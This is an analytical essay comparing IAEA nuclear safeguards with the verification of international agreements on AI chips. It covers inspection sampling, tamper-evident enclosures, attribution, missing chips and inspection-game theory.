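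Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long the state takes, but a number of chips means little without a length of time, because 16,000 chips could finish the same run in 180 days. Inspectors would therefore have to count chip-days, and the limit in this example is about 2.9 million. The IAEA has a related problem with what it calls protracted diversion, in which a state removes a little material at a time.

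The computation a state needs also depends on what it starts with. A stolen model is like highly enriched uranium, because most of the processing has already been done. According to Ansari, fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation that produced it. A state that had stolen a model could therefore adapt it with about 320 chips in 90 days, or 3,200 chips in nine days.

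The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary. A similar table for chips could not last two decades. If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, the number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to 1,000 in five years, and faster chips would reduce it further.

Aarne and Petrie want governments to monitor such thresholds and renegotiate them. They also argue that an agreement only has to control the moving frontier, because whoever has the most compute will still have the best AI and can use it to defend against weaker systems. This argument is reasonable if the parties mainly fear that a rival will pull ahead, since pulling further ahead keeps requiring more chips. It is weaker if they fear a fixed capability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, because the number of chips needed for that keeps shrinking.

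### Racing the training run

Inspections can prevent a state from benefiting only if

*detection time + response time < tampering time + training time*

Both sides of this condition are measured from when the state begins altering chips. The response is complete only when other states have stopped the training or removed the advantage it would bring, so a diplomatic protest does not count.

A planner as pessimistic as the IAEA should assume that the state has already developed its attack and practised on spare chips. Tampering time then includes only the work repeated for each server or chip. At three minutes per eight-chip server, 25 technicians using an attack like TEE.fail could unlock 32,000 chips in one working day. At three days per chip, 410 machines using the ion-beam attack described earlier would need about 235 days to unlock the same number.

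Suppose inspectors need 14 days to confirm what they have found and governments need another 45 days to stop the training. These numbers are invented, and 45 days is fast for governments. Inspectors could then leave at most the following gaps between visits:

| Attack | Tampering | Training | Longest gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion beam, one chip at a time | 235 days | 90 days | 266 days |
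| Three minutes per server | 1 day | 90 days | 32 days |
| Three minutes per server, starting from a stolen model | 1 day | 9 days | No gap is short enough |

This assumes that the next visit is certain to reveal the tampering. In the first week of the ion-beam attack, there might be only a few hundred altered chips for an inspector to find, so the actual gaps between visits would have to be shorter. Even so, physical work that a state must repeat on every chip gives inspectors months to detect it, and that time may be more useful than the money the work costs the attacker.

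Governments would respond too slowly to the stolen model even if inspectors noticed the tampering on the first day. The response would have to be automatic, such as a licence that expires within days, and work on chips whose protection the state had just attacked.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, calls the right-hand side of the condition "breakout time", the time between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Destroying chips would lengthen it, but the proposal describes this as not clearly worth the cost, because inspectors are expected to be able to track chips and verify what they do. Until the technology for that matures, the chips would probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

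### Three hundred chips out of 100,000

Inspectors cannot examine every chip at every visit, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors pick 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being an unaltered chip, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

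Inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip when they pick one. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, each pick finds one with a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 picks falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26%. The IAEA also treats selection and recognition separately, and warns that a sampling plan designed for a 90% chance of detection may achieve less if the measurements are poor.

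| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chips inspected | Share recognised | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10 | All | 98% |
| 1,000 | 300 | All | 95% |
| 1,000 | 300 | Half | 78% |
| 1,000 | 600 | Half | 95% |
| 100 | 300 | All | 26% |

Sampling works very well while a forbidden run needs 32,000 chips, but much less well once 100 are enough. Inspectors would have to examine about 2,950 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered ones.

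Repeating the inspection helps only if the inspectors missed the altered chips by bad luck. In that case, two visits with a 78% chance of detection each give a combined chance of 95%. But "recognising half" could also mean that the inspectors' instruments can detect only half of the known ways to open an enclosure. A state would use one method on all 1,000 chips. If the inspectors think their instruments are as likely as not to detect that method, their overall chance is only about 48%, and a second visit adds almost nothing. How often inspectors notice a good attack on a seal therefore matters more than the size of the sample.

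Inspection can also be expensive. If examining a chip destroyed it, inspecting 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million per visit, or $108 million a year for monthly visits. That is far less than a state's $20 billion of strategic value. But inspecting fifty such fleets, with 5 million chips in total, would cost $5.4 billion a year, slightly more than the one-time cost of $5 billion to protect every chip at $1,000 each. Inspectors would therefore have to examine most of the sampled chips without destroying them.

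### Tampering that leaves no trace

An opened enclosure stays damaged, but a state can put the original firmware back before the inspectors arrive. The chance of a successful inspection depends on "persistence times", the periods during which evidence remains detectable, and the glossary takes these into account. Nuclear work tends to leave lasting evidence. Years later, inspectors can still find particles of enriched uranium by wiping a surface with a cloth. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

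Fixed inspection dates make this much worse. If inspectors come every 60 days and a forbidden run takes 30, the state can start the day after one visit, finish, and restore the firmware about a month before the next. If there is instead a 1-in-60 chance of a visit on any given day, inspectors make the same number of visits on average, but the chance of a visit during the run is 40%. They must also arrive without warning, because a day's notice could be enough to restore the firmware.

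Some IAEA inspections are unannounced, and others are random with short notice. At factories that make reactor fuel, operators send data about their work to a "mailbox" almost as it happens, before they know whether an inspector will come. A data centre could similarly file a signed record every night of what each chip had done. A state that lied would then have to keep its chips consistent with a record it could no longer change.

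The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law on exported chips, may not require surprise visits. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one of several acceptable security measures. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that a company could move incriminating items before a scheduled audit. The Commerce Department could still choose random audits, but the bill's wording does not require them.

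Designers can also make the chips keep evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would have to keep records that explain every snapshot, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check those records. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when someone switches them off, so that the owner has to explain each gap. They also suggest watching the racks with tamper-resistant cameras.

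However, Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware, and the logs might too. A state that controls the firmware might stop the snapshots or fake harmless ones. Inspectors could compare the snapshots and logs with independent measurements of power use and network traffic from instruments outside the chip, provided the state had not tampered with those too.

### Iraq before 1991

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and correctly found that all the material Iraq had declared was there. But Iraq was also enriching uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site, that inspectors did not check. The secret work went on for most of a decade, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Opening more declared containers would not have helped, because a random sample can only include items on the declared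 list.

Iraq also came close to testing the time condition. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it started a crash programme to remove highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors checked that fuel about twice a year. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel.

The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors had dismantled it by the late 1990s. They returned in 2002 and found no sign that Iraq had restarted it, but the United States invaded in 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq had done so. After inspectors have failed badly to detect a programme, governments may not believe a later report that there is none, even if it is correct.

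The IAEA's reforms began in 1993 with Programme 93+2. Inspectors had mostly verified that a state's declaration was correct, and now they would also check that it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on the same two tests of correctness and completeness.

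It is still much harder to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. In 2024 the Additional Protocol was in force in 137 of the states with comprehensive inspections, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could say this only of the material they had declared.

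### North Korea from 1992 to 2003

North Korea let inspectors in in May 1992 and declared that it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA could not tell whether the hidden plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and in February 1993 it demanded access to the sites.

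North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

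Detection worked well in North Korea, since it took months and came more than ten years before the first nuclear test. Governments did not use that time to reach a lasting solution, although the freeze delayed the bomb. A state leaving an AI agreement might give no more notice than North Korea did.

### Iran since 2002

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had breached its obligations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from the end of 2006.

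A 2015 agreement limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium and gave inspectors unusually close access. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

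Iran did much of this openly. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and the IAEA reported the growing stock every few months. By June 2025 the stock was about 441 kilograms, including about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than ten significant quantities, in a form with a conversion time of one to three weeks. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach again on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

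The attacks damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September 2025. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the enriched uranium for five months, so the response had left other governments without their best source of information about what remained.

In both North Korea and Iran, some of the crucial information came from outside the inspection system. Aarne and Petrie expect the same for chips, with intelligence agencies watching for unexplained buildings and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour.

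### How far the comparison holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds substantial similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements. In both cases, inspectors have to check companies as well as governments, count items that also have civilian uses across a whole country, protect secrets, and face well-resourced adversaries. Baker thinks that with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. But when Baker wrote, governments gave AI security a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they would probably accept less expense and intrusion.

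Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because each has a serial number and is either in the data centre or not. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, its operator cannot be sure whether 80 kilograms (ten significant quantities) has gone missing. The IAEA has to use statistics to decide whether a gap in the plant's accounts is suspicious.

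A state could still show inspectors a dummy chip, or borrow a chip from another site for the day. States can use the same tricks with nuclear fuel, and the IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting several sites at once. For chips, inspectors could ask every device to sign a new random number at the same moment, which would work unless the state had copied the devices' signing keys.

Verification is also easier because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider today's chip factories too large and complex to hide, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Of the three tasks, they expect finding undeclared chips to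 become impractical first as the number of chips needed falls.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The 32,000 chips in the example above are 0.16% of the total, so a count that was 99% complete could miss several times that number.

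Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They would detect a secret site with 32,000 chips, but if the number of chips needed halved every year, such a site would fall below the satellites' limit within two years. A secret plutonium programme is easier to detect because it needs a reactor and a chemical plant, and its material is radioactive. Ansari notes that border guards cannot detect chips by radiation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

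Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips that are already monitored, arguing that cutting power to the whole building is a reliable last resort if every other check fails. This works against a company, but a state can deny access to the switch, much as North Korea denied access to its waste sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need the inspected state's cooperation from methods that do not, such as satellite imaging. If a state expelled its inspectors, other states would have only the methods that don't need cooperation, which work worst on small sites.

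The nuclear system also had decades to recover from its mistakes. Iraq's secret programme came to light more than twenty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the Additional Protocol followed six years later. Chip governance may not have as long. Developing on-chip mechanisms and getting them into enough chips could take about seven years. If the necessary computation halved every year, the number of chips needed in the example would fall from 32,000 to about 250 in that time.

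## Whether a break can be noticed and traced to a state

The sampling odds in the last section depended on a guess about how often inspectors recognise an altered chip. Even when they do recognise one, the owner can say that a repair damaged it, and the government can say that somebody else did it. A state is caught only if all four of these things happen:

1. The intrusion leaves a mark.
2. An inspector finds the mark.
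3. The inspector can rule out accidents and ordinary maintenance.
4. Investigators can connect the intrusion to a government.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that these four steps have success rates of 90%, 50%, 70% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of catching the state is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 19%. If inspectors found 90% of the marks instead of 50%, the chance would rise only to 34%. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, the state would not be caught in about one break in three.

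### What the seal tests found

A seal is a simple form of tamper evidence that shows whether somebody has opened a container. Stopping an intruder or responding immediately is often impractical, and finding out later may be good enough (American Scientist, 2006).

Roger Johnston's team ran the best-known public tests of tamper-indicating seals at two US government laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 types, some of which governments used or were considering for nuclear security and arms control. The team defeated all of them with quick, low-tech methods. *Physical security and tamper-indicating devices* reported the same result for 94 types, including electronic ones. The team continued this work in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), and by the time of *Vulnerability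 Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) it had studied 244 types and 393 attacks. About 19% of the 244 types had a role in nuclear safeguards.

For a set of 213 seals, the team recorded what an attack required:

| | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one person to defeat the seal | 1 minute | 2.7 minutes |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 5 hours |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $144 |
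| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 42 cents |

The second and third rows correspond to the one-off cost *F*, and the other two to the cost per chip *c*. If 100,000 chips each had a typical seal from this set, one person could defeat all the seals in about 42 working weeks, with $9,000 in materials.

Seal prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 1.6 seconds, on average, to the time needed to defeat a seal, and price explained about 2% of the variation in those times. A government therefore can't assume that an expensive enclosure will reveal tampering.

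In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia define defeating a seal as opening and resealing it without being detected, so every defeat they count went unnoticed by definition. The tests show that an undetected attack was possible on each seal, but they don't give the share of attempts that inspectors would catch. Measuring that would require giving inspectors a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without telling them which were which.

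Los Alamos National Laboratory also cautioned that defeating one seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed, because an attacker may still have to get past guards and cameras. The team thought that small, cheap changes to many seals, or to how people used them, could improve them greatly.

Seals are harder to rely on under an international agreement than in a company's own warehouse. Johnston, Warner and colleagues, in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, stress that domestic and international safeguards differ in kind. A company that seals its own warehouse wants the seal to work, but under an international agreement the building's owner may be the attacker, with months to practise unobserved on spare seals.

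### Newer seals

The IAEA has tried to find weaknesses before a seal's design is final. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes VOID-3, an adhesive label developed for the agency, which people tried to defeat from the start of the design work. This approach takes longer and costs more, but designers of a governed chip would have even more reason to use it, since they can't easily replace an enclosure after delivery.

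The IAEA also uses electronic seals that record when somebody opens them. In the early 2020s it began replacing its metal seals, which inspectors had to send back to Vienna for checking, with a type they can check on site. Faster checking helps because if inspectors discover an intrusion weeks later, the deadline for a response may have passed. These newer seals lack public tests comparable to Johnston's.

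Poor inspection routines can undermine even a good seal. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines and concluded in 2011 that the state's procedures for using them were not at all effective. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, use "security theater" for measures that look protective but barely hinder a malicious adversary, and they found it in nuclear safeguards too. An AI agreement would risk security theater if its inspectors photographed thousands of intact-looking enclosures but never had a laboratory take one apart.

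### Proof that nothing has happened

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence, erase it or fit a counterfeit seal. Johnston, Warner and colleagues proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it at the first sign of tampering. An inspector who asks for the secret and doesn't get it knows that something has happened, and the attacker can't restore the secret once it's gone.

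Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI chips send "all OK" signals, which apply the same principle over a network. Each chip would send frequent signed messages while its sensors detect nothing wrong, and inspectors would investigate any chip that stops sending them. The tamper sensors must be able to erase the signing key, because otherwise an opened chip could keep sending "all OK" messages. A copied key would defeat both these signals and location checks.

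Missing signals can also have innocent causes. Suppose 100,000 chips each send a signal every hour and one signal in 10,000 gets lost. Inspectors would then have 240 missing signals a day to explain. If they waited for three missed signals in a row, random losses would almost never trigger an investigation, but an attacker would have a few more hours before one began. A power cut would still silence every chip in a building at once, and the state that owns the building can cause one deliberately.

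Cameras could show what happened during the silence. Data centres usually have cameras already, but inspectors would need tamper-resistant ones, placed so that they reveal nothing about the computation. Footage can still disappear, as it did after apparent sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj in Iran in June 2021. The IAEA had four cameras there. One was destroyed, and its storage unit was missing when Iran handed over the remains. The agency knew who had controlled the workshop, but it couldn't recover the footage or establish why it was gone.

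### Enclosures with a physical fingerprint

Tiny manufacturing irregularities in an enclosure can generate the chip's key, so drilling through the wall destroys the key. Engineers call such a source of keys a physically unclonable function (PUF). One way to build a PUF is to embed a conductive mesh in the wall and measure the mesh's electrical properties. A second enclosure made from the same drawings would produce a different key.

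A German team led by Vincent Immler has built small versions for circuit boards. They made 115 covers from ordinary flexible circuit material and tested them under changing conditions and physical attack. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140, the second-highest level. The work is encouraging for manufacturing, but a circuit board is much smaller and cooler than a rack of AI accelerators.

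Petrie and Aarne list several weaknesses. Calculating the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so an enclosure may need those sensors too. The key also passes through the chip's circuits when the chip uses it, and an attacker with good equipment might read it there. If the chip needs the key to decrypt its firmware, a single leaked copy of that firmware could let a state run every chip it had opened.

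These weaknesses matter less if the fingerprint only has to provide evidence. A state with leaked firmware could use the chips it had opened, but it couldn't make them sign with their original keys unless it had copied the keys too.

### Listening for changes with radio

Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a metal case. Waves from one antenna bounce off the walls, boards and cables before reaching the other, and inserting a metal object changes the pattern that arrives. The system records a reference pattern while the case is known to be intact and compares later measurements with it.

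At each frequency, it calculates

*d* = 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* is the current signal strength and *b* is the reference. If the two are equal, *d* is 0. If one is twice the other, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a working server, because its fans turned and its process
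temperatures varied by more than 20°C. The researchers first took 300 measurements of the undisturbed server and ignored the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. A robot then spent ten days repeatedly inserting a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres deep at 117 positions.

The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions when it used a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 when it used radio chips costing less than $5 each. In both cases, the researchers set the threshold so that no measurement of the untouched server caused a false alarm.

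These results are good, but they apply only to the well-covered part of the server, which has 117 of the 170 positions where a needle could enter. The antennas covered most of the other 53 poorly. If the system missed every insertion there, it would detect only about two-thirds of all insertions, even with the laboratory instrument. More antennas could cover those positions. Staat and colleagues also drilled the holes beforehand, tested only metal needles and didn't expose the server to the cold, damp or shocks of shipping. They recommend that an independent team try to defeat a finished system.

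The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the threshold after collecting the measurements. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3 a day. Across the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 chips, that rate would produce 3,750 false alarms a day, though the true rate may be far lower.

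The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If each server had one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to look into about 34 a day, which would be a nuisance but possible. If each alarm permanently disabled the server, the owner would lose most of the fleet within a year. Limiting the loss to 1% a year would require no more than one false alarm per server in a century. Chips that destroy themselves when opened therefore need much more reliable sensors than chips that only provide evidence of tampering.

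### Heat and repairs

Cooling makes all these enclosures harder to build. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A barrier around both needs openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path through, and using radio to check the foam's shape. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Nobody has yet demonstrated that these arrangements can both remove enough heat and withstand an attack by a state laboratory.

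An attacker can use repairs as an innocent explanation for opened enclosures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused about 78% of those stops, or roughly six a day. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 38 a day. If one in ten required opening an enclosure, technicians would open about 1,400 a year. A state that wanted to alter 1,000 chips could try to do it during those repairs.

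Inspectors could require a witness or a camera at every repair, but 1,400 witnessed repairs a year would be expensive and slow. The other approach is to make repairs rarer by including spare accelerators in a sealed rack to take over when others fail, much as a solid-state drive has spare memory. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where a failed chip interrupts the paths between its neighbours. But spare chips cost money, and a bigger enclosure gives the attacker more chips for each successful break.

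Inspectors also make mistakes. If they examined 300 chips per visit and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would flag about three chips each time, even in a country that never cheated. A second test would clear most of these if the mistakes were random, but it would not clear a chip that a careless technician had damaged. Several chips with the same unusual damage and no repair records would be much stronger evidence of cheating than one scratched enclosure.

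### From a damaged chip to a government

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators try to work out how an attack happened, what kind of operation was behind it, and who ordered it and why. They can be sure about the technical method but unsure who ordered the attack. How far they get depends on their skill, the time they have, the attacker's mistakes and how much their political leaders care about the answer.

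For a governed chip, a laboratory might prove that somebody opened the enclosure, and entry records might show who could have reached it. Concluding that a ministry ordered the work would usually take further evidence or an inference about who benefited. How difficult this is depends on where the evidence turns up:

| Evidence | Whom it points to | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered chip in a declared national data centre | The state or company that runs the building | Whether an employee or a foreign saboteur did it |
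| Smuggled chip | The last recorded buyer | Who uses it now, and whether a government knew |
| Forged licence made with a stolen key | The owner of the chip named in the licence | Who stole the key |
| Missing chip | The last registered owner | Whether the owner lost it, sold it or hid it |

A violation is easiest to trace in a declared data centre because the chips there already have a known custodian. Aarne and Petrie want a chip registry partly because other states can respond to a violation only if they know who controls the devices. Even then, the government could blame a private company. Aarne and Petrie cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, as an example of the cheating a company can organise without help from a state.

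An agreement could avoid much of this argument by making each state responsible for the governed chips on its territory, whoever tampers with them. Investigators would then only have to prove that the tampering happened there. The rule would encourage governments to supervise their companies, but it would also let a foreign agency get a rival state blamed by sabotaging chips on that state's territory. Governments might accept that risk if a violation usually led to closer inspection, but might refuse if it usually led to severe sanctions.

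Smuggled chips are hard to trace to a state because a chain of front companies can separate the recorded buyer from the user. A location check might show that a chip is in the wrong country without showing whose building it is in. If a signing key is stolen, investigators may have nothing to examine, since the theft leaves no mark on the chip. A forged licence would help investigators because each licence names one chip, but a state using forged licences in a closed data centre has no reason to let anybody see them.

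### Knowing without being able to prove it

An intelligence agency may be certain of a violation that its government can't show to anyone else, because the evidence would expose how the agency got it. If the government publishes a photograph from inside a secret building, the owner learns that somebody got in with a camera, and if it publishes an intercepted message, the sender learns which communications are insecure. The agency may then lose the source it needs to detect the next violation.

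Syria's suspected reactor shows how long the gap can last. Israel bombed the building in September 2007. The US government did not publish its evidence, including photographs from inside, until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the site, and it denied that the building was a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely was one. Aarne and Petrie cite the case as a precedent for intelligence agencies supporting international inspectors, although the inspectors got the evidence only after the bombing.

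Intelligence agencies can sometimes expose a break without revealing how they knew about it by telling inspectors where to look. If the inspectors then find 20 opened enclosures, laboratories in several countries can examine them. A surprise visit to the right room would still alert the owner to a leak, but it would attract less attention if inspectors were already making 50 random visits a month. Tipping off inspectors only works while they have access, and it can't help with a secret site they have no right to enter.

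Rid and Buchanan favoured publishing more detail about attacks, because it makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders check it. Physical evidence from chips would make that easier. The dispute over the alleged Supermicro implants showed that officials' suspicions are much less convincing without a device others can examine.

How much proof a government needs also depends on what it intends to do. It might delay a shipment of chips when it is 60% confident, but want near certainty before using force.

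### Missing chips

A state that has opened a chip's enclosure can keep it from inspectors by reporting the chip as lost. It might say that a truck was robbed, a warehouse burned down or a contractor threw away the wrong boxes. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and point out that the excuse is plausible only if chips do go missing fairly often.

Suppose a state has a million governed chips and honestly loses 0.1% of them a year, or 1,000. If the losses were random and inspectors knew the true rate, even 1,300 missing chips would be suspicious. But if the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%, the state could report 3,000 missing chips a year without looking suspicious and hide 2,000 of them. That is far short of the 32,000 needed for the forbidden training run in the last section, but more than six times the 320 needed to adapt a stolen model in 90 days.

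Owners can lower the rate at which chips go missing innocently by accounting for every failed chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a government can't explain a missing working chip by claiming it was thrown away.

Their remedy for chips that still go missing is to refuse them new operating licences. When the current licence runs out, the chip stops working, wherever it is. An honest owner loses nothing, because it no longer had the chip, and it can ask for a new licence if the chip turns up and passes inspection. The other states must be able to confirm the refusal, for example by checking a shared record of every licence issued. Otherwise a state that issues its own licences could report a chip lost and secretly renew its licence.

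The remedy works only if licences are short. With 90-day licences, a state could hide 320 freshly licensed chips and finish adapting the stolen model before the licences expired. With seven-day licences, it would need more than 4,100 chips to finish in time. Petrie and Aarne also warn that if a licence limits clock cycles but has no expiry date, an owner could save up a chip's allowance by leaving it switched off, then report the chip lost and use it for months. An expiry date prevents this only if the chip has a clock that the owner can't stop or turn back.

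A state that has broken the licence check can ignore the refusal of a licence. But it will probably ruin some chips while developing the attack, and it will have to explain where they went. If a government reported an unusual number of losses soon after receiving a new type of chip, other states would have a reason to send inspectors before the attack was finished.

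## Deterrence by denial and by punishment in formal models

Early inspections deter a state only if it expects to lose something when inspectors find evidence of tampering. A sealed enclosure deters by denial because it makes an attack expensive and likely to fail. A threat to stop selling chips to any state that opens an enclosure deters by punishment. The punishment comes after the attack and does not make the attack harder.

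Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) analysed the distinction between denial and punishment with Cold War Europe in mind. NATO troops might stop a Soviet invasion, whereas American bombers could only retaliate for one. In Snyder's account, an attacker considers how much it wants the prize, how likely the defender is to respond in each possible way (including not at all), what losses it would suffer from each response, and whether it would still win the prize. Denial lowers the attacker's chance of winning, and punishment raises its expected losses.

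Denial can work without a political decision, which is an advantage over punishment. For example, a chip can erase its key when someone opens it, without a minister having to decide whether to risk a trade war. Punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so the attacker may doubt that it will come.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a government can make a threat credible by making it hard for itself to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if thousands of American soldiers had died there, the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. A chip-exporting country could do something similar by passing a law that automatically suspends deliveries after confirmed tampering. The government could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

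Schelling also stressed that a threat has to include a promise. The threatened state must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. If it expects export controls to tighten whatever it does, threatening to tighten them gives it no reason to leave the chips alone.

### Why inspectors and violators both randomise

An inspection game models an inspector who wants to avoid unnecessary visits and a state that wants to cheat unnoticed. If the inspector always visits, the state complies and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the state cheats, so the inspector has a reason to start again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that one side always wants to change its choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

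Suppose that the state's penalty for getting caught is *b* times its gain from a successful violation. Cheating and complying are then equally attractive if the chance of a visit is 1/(1 + *b*). This is 50% if the penalty equals the gain, and about 9% if the penalty is ten times the gain.

How often the state cheats depends on the inspector's costs. If a visit costs $9 million and catching a violation saves the inspecting governments $900 million, visits pay for themselves only if the state cheats more than 1% of the time. In equilibrium, it cheats exactly 1% of the time. If the penalty is larger, the inspector visits less often and the state cheats as much as before.

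The result changes if the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, in which the inspector announces the probability of a visit and lets a random device decide whether to go. If the penalty equals the gain and the announced probability is 51%, cheating brings a loss on average, so the state complies, even though the inspector visits about as often as before. The state can't gain the same advantage by announcing its own probability of cheating, because it can't openly declare that it might break the rules.

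*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, considers this kind of leadership a natural fit for inspections. It also fits the observation in *Inspector Leadership* that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. But the announcement has to be binding. Inspectors who see only compliance will be tempted to skip visits, and the governments that pay for the visits will be tempted even more. Funding the visits several years ahead and letting the inspected state check the random draws afterwards would help.

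A fixed number of visits causes another problem, because the state can count them. In von Stengel's model, an inspector has *m* visits to spread over *n* periods and always catches a violation in the same period as a visit. With one visit and one planned violation, the opportunity to cheat is worth (*n* − 1)/(*n* + *b*) of the prize to the state. The table gives this share for a year of monthly decisions, using von Stengel's general formula for more than one visit.

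| Visits in 12 months | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 19% |
| 3 | 55% | 5% |

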